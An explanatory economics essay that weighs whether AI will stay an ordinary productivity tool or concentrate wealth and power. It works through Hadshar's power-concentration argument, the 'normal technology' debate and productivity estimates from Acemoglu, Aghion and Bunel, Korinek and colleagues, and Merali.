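# AI as an ordinary productivity tool: modest gains, many competitors and the concentration of power

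## From AI wealth to concentrated power: the argument and the ways it could fail

Power is concentrated when a few people can make important decisions that nobody else can check. Several executives and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think that AI could lead to this, because it will create enormous wealth that will collect around the people who control the technology. This argument can fail in two ways. First, AI may turn out to be a productivity tool, a technology that makes existing work cheaper or better while people remain necessary to most of it and economic growth stays within its historical range. In that case, AI would not create enormous wealth. Second, AI may create that wealth, but so many firms and open projects may have capable AI that nobody controls the technology. How much AI adds to output and how many people control it are separate questions.

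### What AI developers promise

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in its charter that its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity once machines build the datacentres. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI would be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years if progress kept to its trend, and that there were trillions of dollars a year to be made from it.

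The growth forecasts that go with this are far above past growth rates. US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) collected insiders' forecasts: 10 to 15% a year from Amodei, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, an economy that doubles every year at some point in the 2030s. Income doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth and in five years at 15%. Rises of this size are the promised wealth effects of AI, which are different from the economist's "wealth effect", in which people spend more because their assets have gained value.

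Some of these numbers are less certain than they sound. In October 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a meeting in Bangkok that one of the company's models showed US output reaching $44 trillion by 2030, from just over $30 trillion now. Reuters' *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026) describes this figure as a forecast. It matches the most extreme of three scenarios that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's own institute. They do not call any of the scenarios a prediction or give any of them a probability. In their modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) surveyed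 five groups, including AI company employees, and the median respondent in each expected growth of 2.5%.

### From wealth to control in four premises

The people who promise wealth from AI also warn that it could concentrate power. Amodei has warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them, and Fortune (2026) reported that he was uncomfortable with the power gathering in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies hold power through superintelligence and one in which people hold it in a decentralised way.

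Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, worked out the steps in between. She wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile that the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published in 2025. Condensed, her case comes to four premises:

1. AI replaces most human labour, because it does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people do.
2. One developer, or a few, gain a lasting lead over everyone else.
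3. The income that used to go to workers flows to the people who own or control the leading AI.
4. Institutions that depended on ordinary people, as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, stop depending on them, and ordinary people lose their hold over those institutions.

The conclusion is that a very small number of people end up making all the important decisions about the future.

Hadshar's main point about the replacement of labour is that AI could take over many kinds of work at once, whereas the water mill and the spinning jenny each took over one. She cites a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers gave even odds that all occupations would be automated only by 2116. The two questions sound so alike that the gap of seven decades makes the survey poor support for any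 particular date, and the survey also predates today's models. Her other point does not depend on dates. Large undertakings have always needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever needs that many people has to persuade them that the project is at least tolerable, but someone with a workforce of AI systems does not.

The premise of a lasting lead rests on what researchers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which then does better research, and so on. The first developer to automate AI research in this way gets ahead, and rivals who start some months later may never catch up. Developers are trying to do this. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. But rivals can automate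 their research too, so the premise also requires each round of improvement to speed up the next enough to turn a small head start into a large one. Hadshar also mentions cost as a more mundane barrier. By one estimate, training a single model, Grok-4, cost $480 million.

The third premise contains two claims. The first is that income moves from workers to owners. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and Hadshar suggests that a similar share might one day pay for AI labour. In the extreme scenario modelled by Korinek and colleagues, the US labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. The second claim is that the owners are few. The labour share doesn't measure this, since a pension fund with millions of members also owns capital, so the claim needs other evidence. Trammell points out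 in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with Dwarkesh Patel, that much AI wealth arises in private markets, which only large and sophisticated investors can enter.

Hadshar sees three ways institutions might lose control. A small group might use an AI workforce to seize an institution. Some people might become so rich that governments serve them instead of the citizens whose work and taxes governments used to need. Or the public might lose the ability to see what is going on, because events move too fast or powerful people obscure them. She worries most about the three in combination. All of this could happen without anyone abolishing elections. In the American scenario she described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, people still vote, but biased AI systems have helped select the candidates, and a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

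The argument depends more on AI replacing labour than on a lasting lead. Without a lasting lead, AI would have more owners, but they would still not need anyone's labour. Hadshar allows for this case, in which a fairly broad set of organisations could become the new powers and elections would no longer matter much. But most of the argument fails if AI does not replace labour, because workers keep their income and governments keep their reason to care about them. Hadshar told the interviewer that if AI had stopped at the level of the systems then available, she would have worried only about "moderate" concentration, of a kind that has occurred before.

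### Why power might stay distributed

Hadshar gives reasons why her own argument might be wrong, some under the heading "Power might remain distributed by default" and others elsewhere. Each is an objection to a particular premise.

| Reason | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Important abilities, such as persuasion or AI research, have a low ceiling | Replacement of labour (1) |
| Tasks that only people can do become the bottleneck, which makes human labour more valuable | Replacement of labour (1), shift of income (3) |
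| Automated AI research speeds itself up only weakly, so laggards catch up | Lasting lead (2) |
| Progress comes less from expensive training and more from computing power at the time of use, so more companies reach the frontier | Lasting lead (2) |
| Competition keeps putting smarter models in consumers' hands | Lasting lead (2) |
| Governments redistribute the gains and prevent the misuse of large AI workforces | Shift of income (3), loss of institutional hold (4) |
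| Voters, the media and people who are powerful today defend their position | Loss of institutional hold (4) |
| AI makes direct democracy and public transparency easier | Loss of institutional hold (4) |
| People distrust AI that may not pursue its users' goals, so they deploy less of it and hesitate to seize power with it | Replacement of labour (1), loss of institutional hold (4) |

The low-ceiling objection looks weaker than it did, since even Moll and Imas, who doubt explosive growth, think the explosion in capabilities has already begun. The bottleneck objection is more serious because it holds however capable the models become. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) includes a scenario in which some human thinking stays essential to production. AI raises output, but scarce human input limits the rise. Inequality and AI's share of income go up at first,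 and then inequality drifts back towards its old level. The thesis that AI is a "normal technology" is a similar objection. Hadshar replies that the bottleneck might be temporary, and that the owners of capital could do very well in the meantime.

Redistribution is a weaker safeguard than the table might suggest. A government can tax AI companies and send everyone a cheque, which addresses the worry about income but does not give people back the ability to strike. Hadshar expects some redistribution but remains worried because people who live on transfers depend on the goodwill of whoever pays them. Distrust of AI is also a limited safeguard, since it protects people only until developers make their systems reliable, which they are trying to do.

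She conceded to 80,000 Hours that if AI let everyone do far more, there might be no concentration of power to worry about. She does not expect this, because rich people can buy more computing power and so more AI labour. The disagreement is therefore about how much AI labour each person gets, and counting the people with access to some AI model will not resolve it.

### Economic, political and coercive power

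"Power" here means at least three things. Economic power is control over income, property and production. Walmart, the company with the largest revenue in the world, takes in $680 billion a year, equal to about 0.6% of world output. It can choose what to stock and whom to hire, but it cannot pass a law. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people. A small group can hold it even in a country that holds elections, and Hadshar gives Russia as an example. Coercive power is the ability to compel by force. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

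Money can buy political influence, and a successful coup brings control of the treasury, so one kind of power can lead to another, though not always. The sixty soldiers did not need a fortune, and Walmart's shareholders have no army. Modest gains from AI, or a competitive market, directly affect economic power, but it takes a further argument to show that they also protect people from a government with better surveillance or an army that needs fewer soldiers.

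### Measuring the gain, naming the developers

Economists measure what a technology adds to output in two main ways. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the United States it grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI be the next growth engine?* (2025) (ITIF is a technology-policy think tank in Washington). Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that neither more labour nor more capital explains:

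growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (labour share × growth in hours) − (capital share × growth in capital)

Suppose output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, and that 60% of income goes to labour and 40% to capital. Labour productivity then grows by about 2%, and total factor productivity grows by 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 3) = 1.2%. The difference matters for AI because spending on datacentres can raise output per hour by giving the economy more capital, even if the economy uses its labour and capital no more efficiently.

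The number of holders depends partly on whether developers can control who uses their models. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable models of the day. If it sells access over the internet, it can cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run by downloading its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Its maker may or may not also publish the data and code. Once thousands of people have copied such a model, its maker cannot recall it, though they still need computers powerful enough to run it.

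### Four futures

If the gain from AI can be small or large, and the people who control it few or many, there are four combinations.

| | Few holders of control | Many holders of control |
|---|---|---|
| **Small gain** | A few companies sell a useful tool and become about as influential as today's dominant software firms. | AI becomes a cheap, ordinary input that many suppliers offer, and owning it gives nobody much of an advantage. |
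| **Large gain** | Output soars and a handful of people control the systems that produce it, as in Hadshar's argument. | Output soars, but rival firms, governments and open projects all have comparable AI and none can dictate to the rest. |

"Small" means that growth stays within its historical range. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, which adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, fits this definition, but their extreme scenario of 15% annual growth does not. Moll and Imas offer 4 to 5% growth as a sober alternative to the insiders' forecasts, but this would still be about twice the US norm, so a person can reject explosive growth and still expect a large gain.

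"Holders" are the people who can decide what the most capable AI does and who may use it. There may be fewer holders than companies selling the AI if those companies all depend on the same supplier or answer to the same government. Even with many holders, power may not be dispersed. A thousand firms that no longer need workers would leave those workers with as little bargaining power as one such firm would. Each of the four futures therefore raises two questions: how plausible it is, and how it would affect economic, political and coercive power.

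## What it means for AI to be only a productivity tool

The two futures with a small gain assume that AI is only a productivity tool. That assumption is true if AI passes three tests:

1. Growth test: the economy keeps growing at a rate within its historical range.
2. Work test: people remain necessary to most paid work.
3. Time test: AI takes decades to spread through the economy.

The growth test and the work test can give different results. China's economy grew very fast for a quarter of a century and needed hundreds of millions of workers to do it. Conversely, if AI did most jobs only slightly more cheaply than people do, employers would replace their staff but output would barely rise. Workers would then lose their bargaining power while growth stayed ordinary, so the work test matters more than the growth test for concerns about concentrated power.

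The time test explains how a very important technology can pass the growth test. If a technology takes decades to spread, even a huge total gain adds only a little each year. A few years of modest growth therefore prove little about the eventual total.

### Winters, bubbles and general-purpose technologies

An AI winter is a period in which progress in AI stalls and funding dries up. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) links AI winters to boom-and-bust cycles in how innovations spread. AI could be only a productivity tool even without a winter, because models could keep improving every month while businesses were slow to put them to use.

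A financial bubble in AI bursts when investors decide that they have paid too much for AI companies. This could happen even if AI turned out to be revolutionary, since competition might leave the companies that sell it with little profit. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) counts bubbles among the normal effects of a new technology.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses and whose benefits come through many later inventions and reorganisations. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts steam power with better bread ovens, which only help bakers. A general-purpose technology can also be a productivity tool. Electricity changed almost every industry while US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Even this ordinary rate raises output per person almost twentyfold in 150 years.

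Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who think AI is an ordinary technology also expect a change of that size, but over a much longer time. The main disagreement is over whether AI will push economic growth beyond its historical range and do most work without people.

### Where "ordinary" growth ends

An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *t* years ends up (1 + *g*)^*t* times its original size. Small differences in the rate become large over 25 years:

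| Annual growth | Size after 25 years (start = 1) | Compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.64 | – |
| 2.5% | 1.85 | 13% larger |
| 3.5% | 2.36 | 44% larger |
| 10% | 10.8 | 6.6 times as large |

Even an ordinary technology can make its owners extremely rich. If AI raised US growth from 2% to 2.5% a year, few people would notice in any given year. But the US economy now produces just over $30 trillion a year, and after 25 years of faster growth it would produce over $6 trillion a year more than it otherwise would have. A company that kept 3% of this extra output as profit would earn nearly $200 billion a year.

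The upper limit of "ordinary" growth in total output is somewhere near 3.5% a year. If labour productivity grows by 2.3% a year, as it did in the United States from 1947 to 2007, and hours worked rise by 1% a year, output grows by about 3.3%. This limit suits a country with a growing workforce, because if hours worked stay constant, output growth of 3.5% requires productivity to grow about 50% faster than it did in that period.

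How long fast growth lasts also matters. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of broadband raised US growth by about one percentage point, to around 5%, in the late 1990s. Five years of growth at 5% followed by twenty at 2% would multiply output by 1.90, an average of 2.6% a year. Growth of 5.4% a year, the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, would multiply output by 3.7 if it lasted 25 years. The growth test should therefore apply to the average over a decade or two, so that a short boom counts as ordinary but decades of growth at 4 to 5% do not.

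The Bennett School compares the most extreme scenario, growth of 15.4% a year, with China's rise from poverty. China could adopt technology that richer countries already had. Growth at that rate would be unprecedented for the richest economies, which have no richer countries to copy.

### The "normal technology" thesis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that AI is an ordinary technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects, but they deny that these will come suddenly. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical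 breakthroughs.

Their argument begins with the distance between an invention and its effect on the economy. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies turn the methods into applications that people can use. Individuals and firms then decide to adopt the applications. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Each of these happens at its own speed, so a sudden leap in methods does not cause a sudden leap in output. In slides for a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages:

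| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Applications | AI code editors | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals who build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
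| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

Benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI models, measure only the methods. Narayanan points out that AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. The judgement that goes into a legal strategy is much harder to score than answers that are right or wrong, so benchmarks tend to cover the parts of a profession that matter least to its future.

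Newer demonstrations come closer to real work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) noted that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. This is stronger evidence of ability than an exam score, but it does not measure how much agents add to a typical company's output.

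Safety concerns slow adoption even when a product seems to work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. Safety concerns also slow development. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of games against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each version safe enough for public roads before they could learn from it.

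The evidence for the time test is mixed. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of US employees used AI at work, twice the share of two years earlier, and AI took two years to reach a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of their release, but that medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration and training before hospitals use it widely.

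Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a product is different from regular, productive use of it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then increased their use sharply by letting ChatGPT switch to them automatically. The example supports the distinction, but it also shows that a better product can remove some barriers to use almost at once.

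### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that for nearly 40 years afterwards, electricity had little visible effect on productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners electrified their factories by replacing the engine with a large electric motor. They left the shaft, the belts and the machines where they were, and their factories became only slightly more efficient.

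The large gains came after manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand along a shaft, so they could be arranged in the order of the work, as a production line. To do this, manufacturers had to redesign their buildings, reorganise their staff and find new ways to control production. Workers had more autonomy and needed different training. Nobody knew in advance which arrangement would work best, so firms in each industry had to experiment.

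Electricity passes all three tests. It took decades to spread, growth stayed within its historical range, and factories still needed workers. It also shows that a technology can disappoint early on and still be useful.

AI might spread faster than electricity did because it may be able to help reorganise the businesses that use it, which an electric motor could not do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents this as the central argument for rapid diffusion, since future systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment. On the opposing view, regulation, legal liability and the need for infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems are. Electrification is good evidence about technologies that depend on people to reorganise the work, but weaker evidence about AI that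 can do part of the reorganising itself.

### Intelligence, power and the need for people

The work test depends on another part of the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that power matters more than intelligence for the effects of AI. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can do vastly more because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of these tools, so better AI also makes the people who use it more capable.

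In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will far surpass people at few practical tasks, although it has done so at chess. They predict that it will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control, just as much factory work became the operation and monitoring of machines after the industrial revolution.

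Radiology shows that people can remain necessary for reasons other than superior skill. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasts still show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan does not attribute this to any known ability at which radiologists beat AI. A hospital may need a radiologist to accept legal responsibility, for example, or to talk to other doctors. But a government can abolish a legal requirement much more easily than a developer can give AI a missing skill. Workers whose jobs depend on such a requirement have bargaining power only while the requirement remains in force.

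The thesis also leaves open how many people hold power. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and organisations will control AI, which could be true even if only five people or one company controlled it. They expect the harms of normal technologies to include inequality. Thompson argues more directly that winner-take-all markets and powerful monopolies are also normal, as they were with railways, Standard Oil and AT&T.

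### What the authors have clarified

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that by "normal" they meant neither dull nor predictable, though many readers took it that way, and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". They expect AI's effects to be slow even if models improve rapidly. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not regard a weak release as evidence for their view.

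They have become more explicit about what could prove them wrong. The 2025 essay applied the argument about slow economic effects even to a world in which progress in AI methods accelerated without limit. In a footnote to the guide, they admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, the process that drives an intelligence explosion. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference, said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity of this kind, but he was not very worried about one. By contrast, Thompson reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark gives recursive self-improvement a 60% chance of arriving by 2028. If Clark is right, the thesis may hold for only a few more years.

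In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan separated their economic argument from their argument about misuse. A company must reorganise before AI makes it much more productive, but an attacker can cause harm without that delay. Some ways of gaining power also avoid the delay. A security service could use AI to read everyone's messages long before AI had changed the average office.

### The objection that AI is different in kind

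*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts much of their economic forecast. It considers them closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that slow effects do not make a technology normal. Adoption is slow because of institutions, and a technology that enters the economy slowly can still end up replacing most human work.

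Electricity may also be the wrong comparison, because earlier technologies helped people carry out their own decisions, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. It might therefore take over the new tasks that people would otherwise move into. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) reduces the dispute to whether AI can eventually do everything people can. He sees no obvious limit, because developers can pay people to record themselves doing a task and then train AI on the recordings.

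Chess is the reply's best evidence against the work test. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person and a computer together were stronger than a computer alone. By about 2013 the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which matters in chess but not in most jobs. The reply's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle. Human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

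Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered similar criticism from Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. In their guide, they say that people become more capable as their tools improve, so biology does not fix human ability. In their view, vast amounts of computation do not help in forecasting an election as they do in chess, so skilled people with simple tools can be almost as accurate as possible. They also say that an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world, such as the time a clinical trial takes, by improving its own design.

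Outside obstacles are a good reason to expect slow growth at first, but they are a weaker defence of the work test. Whether a person with AI does better than AI alone has to be measured in each occupation, and the answer can change, as it did in chess. Even where people remain useful, one person might direct the AI labour that replaces a thousand others. Humans with AI would still be more capable than AI alone, but almost none of those thousand people would share in the power.

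### Hard cases

**AI proves famous theorems, but growth stays at 2.5%.** AI already produces important mathematics. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. AI is still a productivity tool if growth remains ordinary and most work still needs people. A proof adds to output only when someone uses it to make something, and few people work as mathematicians. But these results weaken one reason to expect AI to stay a productivity tool, the belief that difficult original thinking will always require a person.

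**Free benefits may be missing from GDP.** Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts goods and services at the price people pay for them, so it can miss much of the value of a free chatbot, which could make AI look more ordinary than it is. In a $30 trillion economy, however, the uncounted benefits would have to grow by another $300 billion every year to hide one percentage point of growth. The omission matters less for the argument that wealth leads to control than it does for human welfare, because a benefit nobody pays for does not directly enrich the AI's owner. A free service can still give its owner influence over what people read and believe, which growth figures would not show either.

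**A temporary boom like that of the late 1990s would fit the definition of a productivity tool.** As the earlier calculation showed, growth can be fast for a few years if it then returns to 2%. Such a boom is hard to recognise while it is happening, because its first five years could look exactly like the start of a permanent acceleration. Investors who assume that it will last may pay far too much for AI companies.

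**AI could be an ordinary tool for ten years and then stop being one.** Suppose that two economies each grow at 2.5% a year for ten years, so that both reach 1.28 times their original size. One continues at 2.5% and reaches 1.85 times its original size after 25 years. In the other, AI learns to do most work without people after the first ten years, growth jumps to 10%, and the economy reaches 5.3 times its original size by year 25. A claim that AI is only a productivity tool should therefore specify a date, because it can be true of 2030 and false of 2040. The companies that lead the market in the ordinary decade may also own the most important systems when it ends.

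## How economists estimate the size of the gain

Whether AI passes the growth test depends on how much it adds to output. Most economists who have estimated this start from the same short formula, but their estimates for the next decade range from under 1% to about 20%. Much of the difference comes from the numbers they put into the formula, and some from how they use it.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula is a version of a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a company spends $5 of every $100 of its costs on bookkeeping, and software makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper. The company saves $1, so it can produce the same output for 1% less. Roughly the same sum works for a whole economy:

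gain in total factor productivity ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

With the theorem, economists don't need to know which industries employ the bookkeepers or who buys from whom, because what an economy spends on a task reflects how much the task contributes. This holds only if prices are close to costs. The change must also be small, because a task's share of total cost can shift a lot once the task becomes much cheaper.

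Even a spectacular advance in a small activity therefore adds little to output. If AI did for free a task that had accounted for 0.1% of all costs, output would rise by about 0.1%, however hard the task had been for people.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024. He was responding to forecasts such as that of Goldman Sachs, which expected AI to raise US productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplied four numbers:

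| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work, weighted by wages, that AI could affect | 19.9% | Ratings of tasks that researchers made with help from GPT-4 |
| Part of that work AI could do profitably within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | The average of two early trials, on writing and customer support |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | Industry data |

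Multiplying the first two inputs gives the share of work that AI actually changes, which is 0.199 × 0.23 = 4.6%. The other two give the saving on that work. AI saves labour but not the cost of offices and equipment, so a 27% saving in labour cost lowers the total cost of a task by only 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain in total factor productivity of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. In an economy of $30 trillion, that gain would be worth about $200 billion a year by the end of the decade.

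Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quoted an earlier draft that put the gain at 0.71%. A labour share of 57%, which other economists still use, would account for nearly all of the difference.

Acemoglu then argued that even 0.66% might be too high, because the trials covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. In an easy task, success is clear and doesn't depend much on context. A programmer can test whether code runs, for example, but nobody can quickly tell whether a company has chosen the right strategy. In hard tasks of this sort, AI has to learn mostly by imitating people, so Acemoglu expected it to do less well. He assumed that at most 73% of the affected tasks are easy and that the gain in hard tasks is a quarter as large:

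0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) = 0.53%

He called these assumptions speculative, but they lower the estimate by only a fifth. The 23% matters much more, because the gain would be 2.9% if AI could profitably do all the work it could affect. That 23% is also a doubtful figure for language models. A company that wants a computer vision system often has to pay someone to build it for a single purpose, whereas it can rent a language model that already handles thousands of tasks.

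Output can rise by more than productivity, because companies invest in new equipment when production becomes cheaper. Acemoglu estimated that output would be 0.93 to 1.16% higher after ten years, or up to 1.56% higher if companies invested as heavily as they did in earlier kinds of automation. He pointed out that people gain less than the full rise in output, because they must consume less to pay for the investment.

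### The same formula with other inputs

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula in 2024 and got an answer ten times as large as his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with his and with those of Korinek and colleagues, who wrote the three scenarios for 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure savings on a logarithmic scale, on which 0.30 means a 26% fall in costs, 0.45 a 36% fall and 0.80 a 55% fall.

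| | Work AI could affect | Part of it that AI does | Saving | Labour share | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 (log) | 60% | 0.7% in six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.1% in six years |
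| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about ten times Acemoglu's because they use higher values for three inputs that are multiplied together. Their figure for the work AI could affect is three times his, the part AI does is about twice his, and the saving is one and a half times his. Each of these choices looks defensible on its own. But even 6.8% over a decade is less than 0.7 percentage points a year, which, added to US growth of about 2%, would leave growth within its historical range.

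The formula can also be run backwards to find how much work AI would have to take on to lift growth from 2% to 3.5% a year, the upper limit of "ordinary". Suppose AI halves the labour cost of the work it takes on, and labour is 60% of that work's total cost. AI would then have to take on a third of all the work in the economy within ten years if companies invest heavily in response, or half if they don't. Acemoglu's estimate is under 5%, so the true share could be several times higher and AI would still pass the growth test.

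### An estimate of 20%

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives a more recent estimate, about thirty times as large as Acemoglu's. It reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each did a short professional task, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. The base pay was $15 for any acceptable piece of work, so faster workers earned more per minute. People with AI earned 81.3% more base pay per minute than people without it. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%.

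Merali projected this trend forward. After five more years of 8% cuts, a task would take 0.92⁵ = 66% of the time it takes with current models, so a worker with AI would be 1.813 ÷ 0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as one without it. That is a gain of 175.1%, which he took as the average for the decade. He then applied Acemoglu's framework:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = 19.9%

A gain of this size would raise annual US growth by about 1.8 percentage points, enough to put it above the ordinary range. But the calculation differs from Acemoglu's in two ways unrelated to better models.

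Merali left out the 23%. He assumed that AI would be profitable in every task it could affect, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages. That is a fair criticism of the 23%, which came from computer vision. But companies may be slow to adopt even profitable technology, so they may not use AI for all of this work within ten years. Restoring the 23% reduces the 20% to 4.6%.

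The other difference is that Merali multiplied by a productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving. If a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive, a task that used to cost $100 in labour costs $100 ÷ 2.75 = $36, a saving of 64%. The productivity gain is 175%, but a cost saving can't exceed 100%. Acemoglu also treats productivity gains and cost savings as the same thing, but this makes little difference with his smaller numbers because a productivity gain of 27% is a cost saving of 21%.

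| Version of the calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As Merali published it | 19.9% |
| With the 23% restored | 4.6% |
| With a 64% cost saving in place of the 175% gain | 7.2% |
| With both changes | 1.7% |

The conversion to 64% is cautious because it assumes that customers buy the same amount of consulting and analysis as before. If they bought more as the price fell, and kept spending the same share of their money on this work, the logarithmic scale would be right, and the gain would be 11.5% without the 23% adjustment and 2.6% with it. Merali's original figure would hold if customers wanted 2.75 times as many reports and valued the last one as highly as the first, which is unlikely for most reports.

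Merali's choice of year five, by contrast, lowers his estimate. A gain "over ten years" should describe the tenth year, and by then his trend would make workers with AI more than four times as productive. The cost saving would be 76% and the gain 8.6%. Further progress would add very little, because even if the labour in all the affected tasks became free, total costs would fall by only 0.199 × 0.57 = 11%. The gain could be much larger only if AI affected more kinds of work or people bought far more of what it makes cheap.

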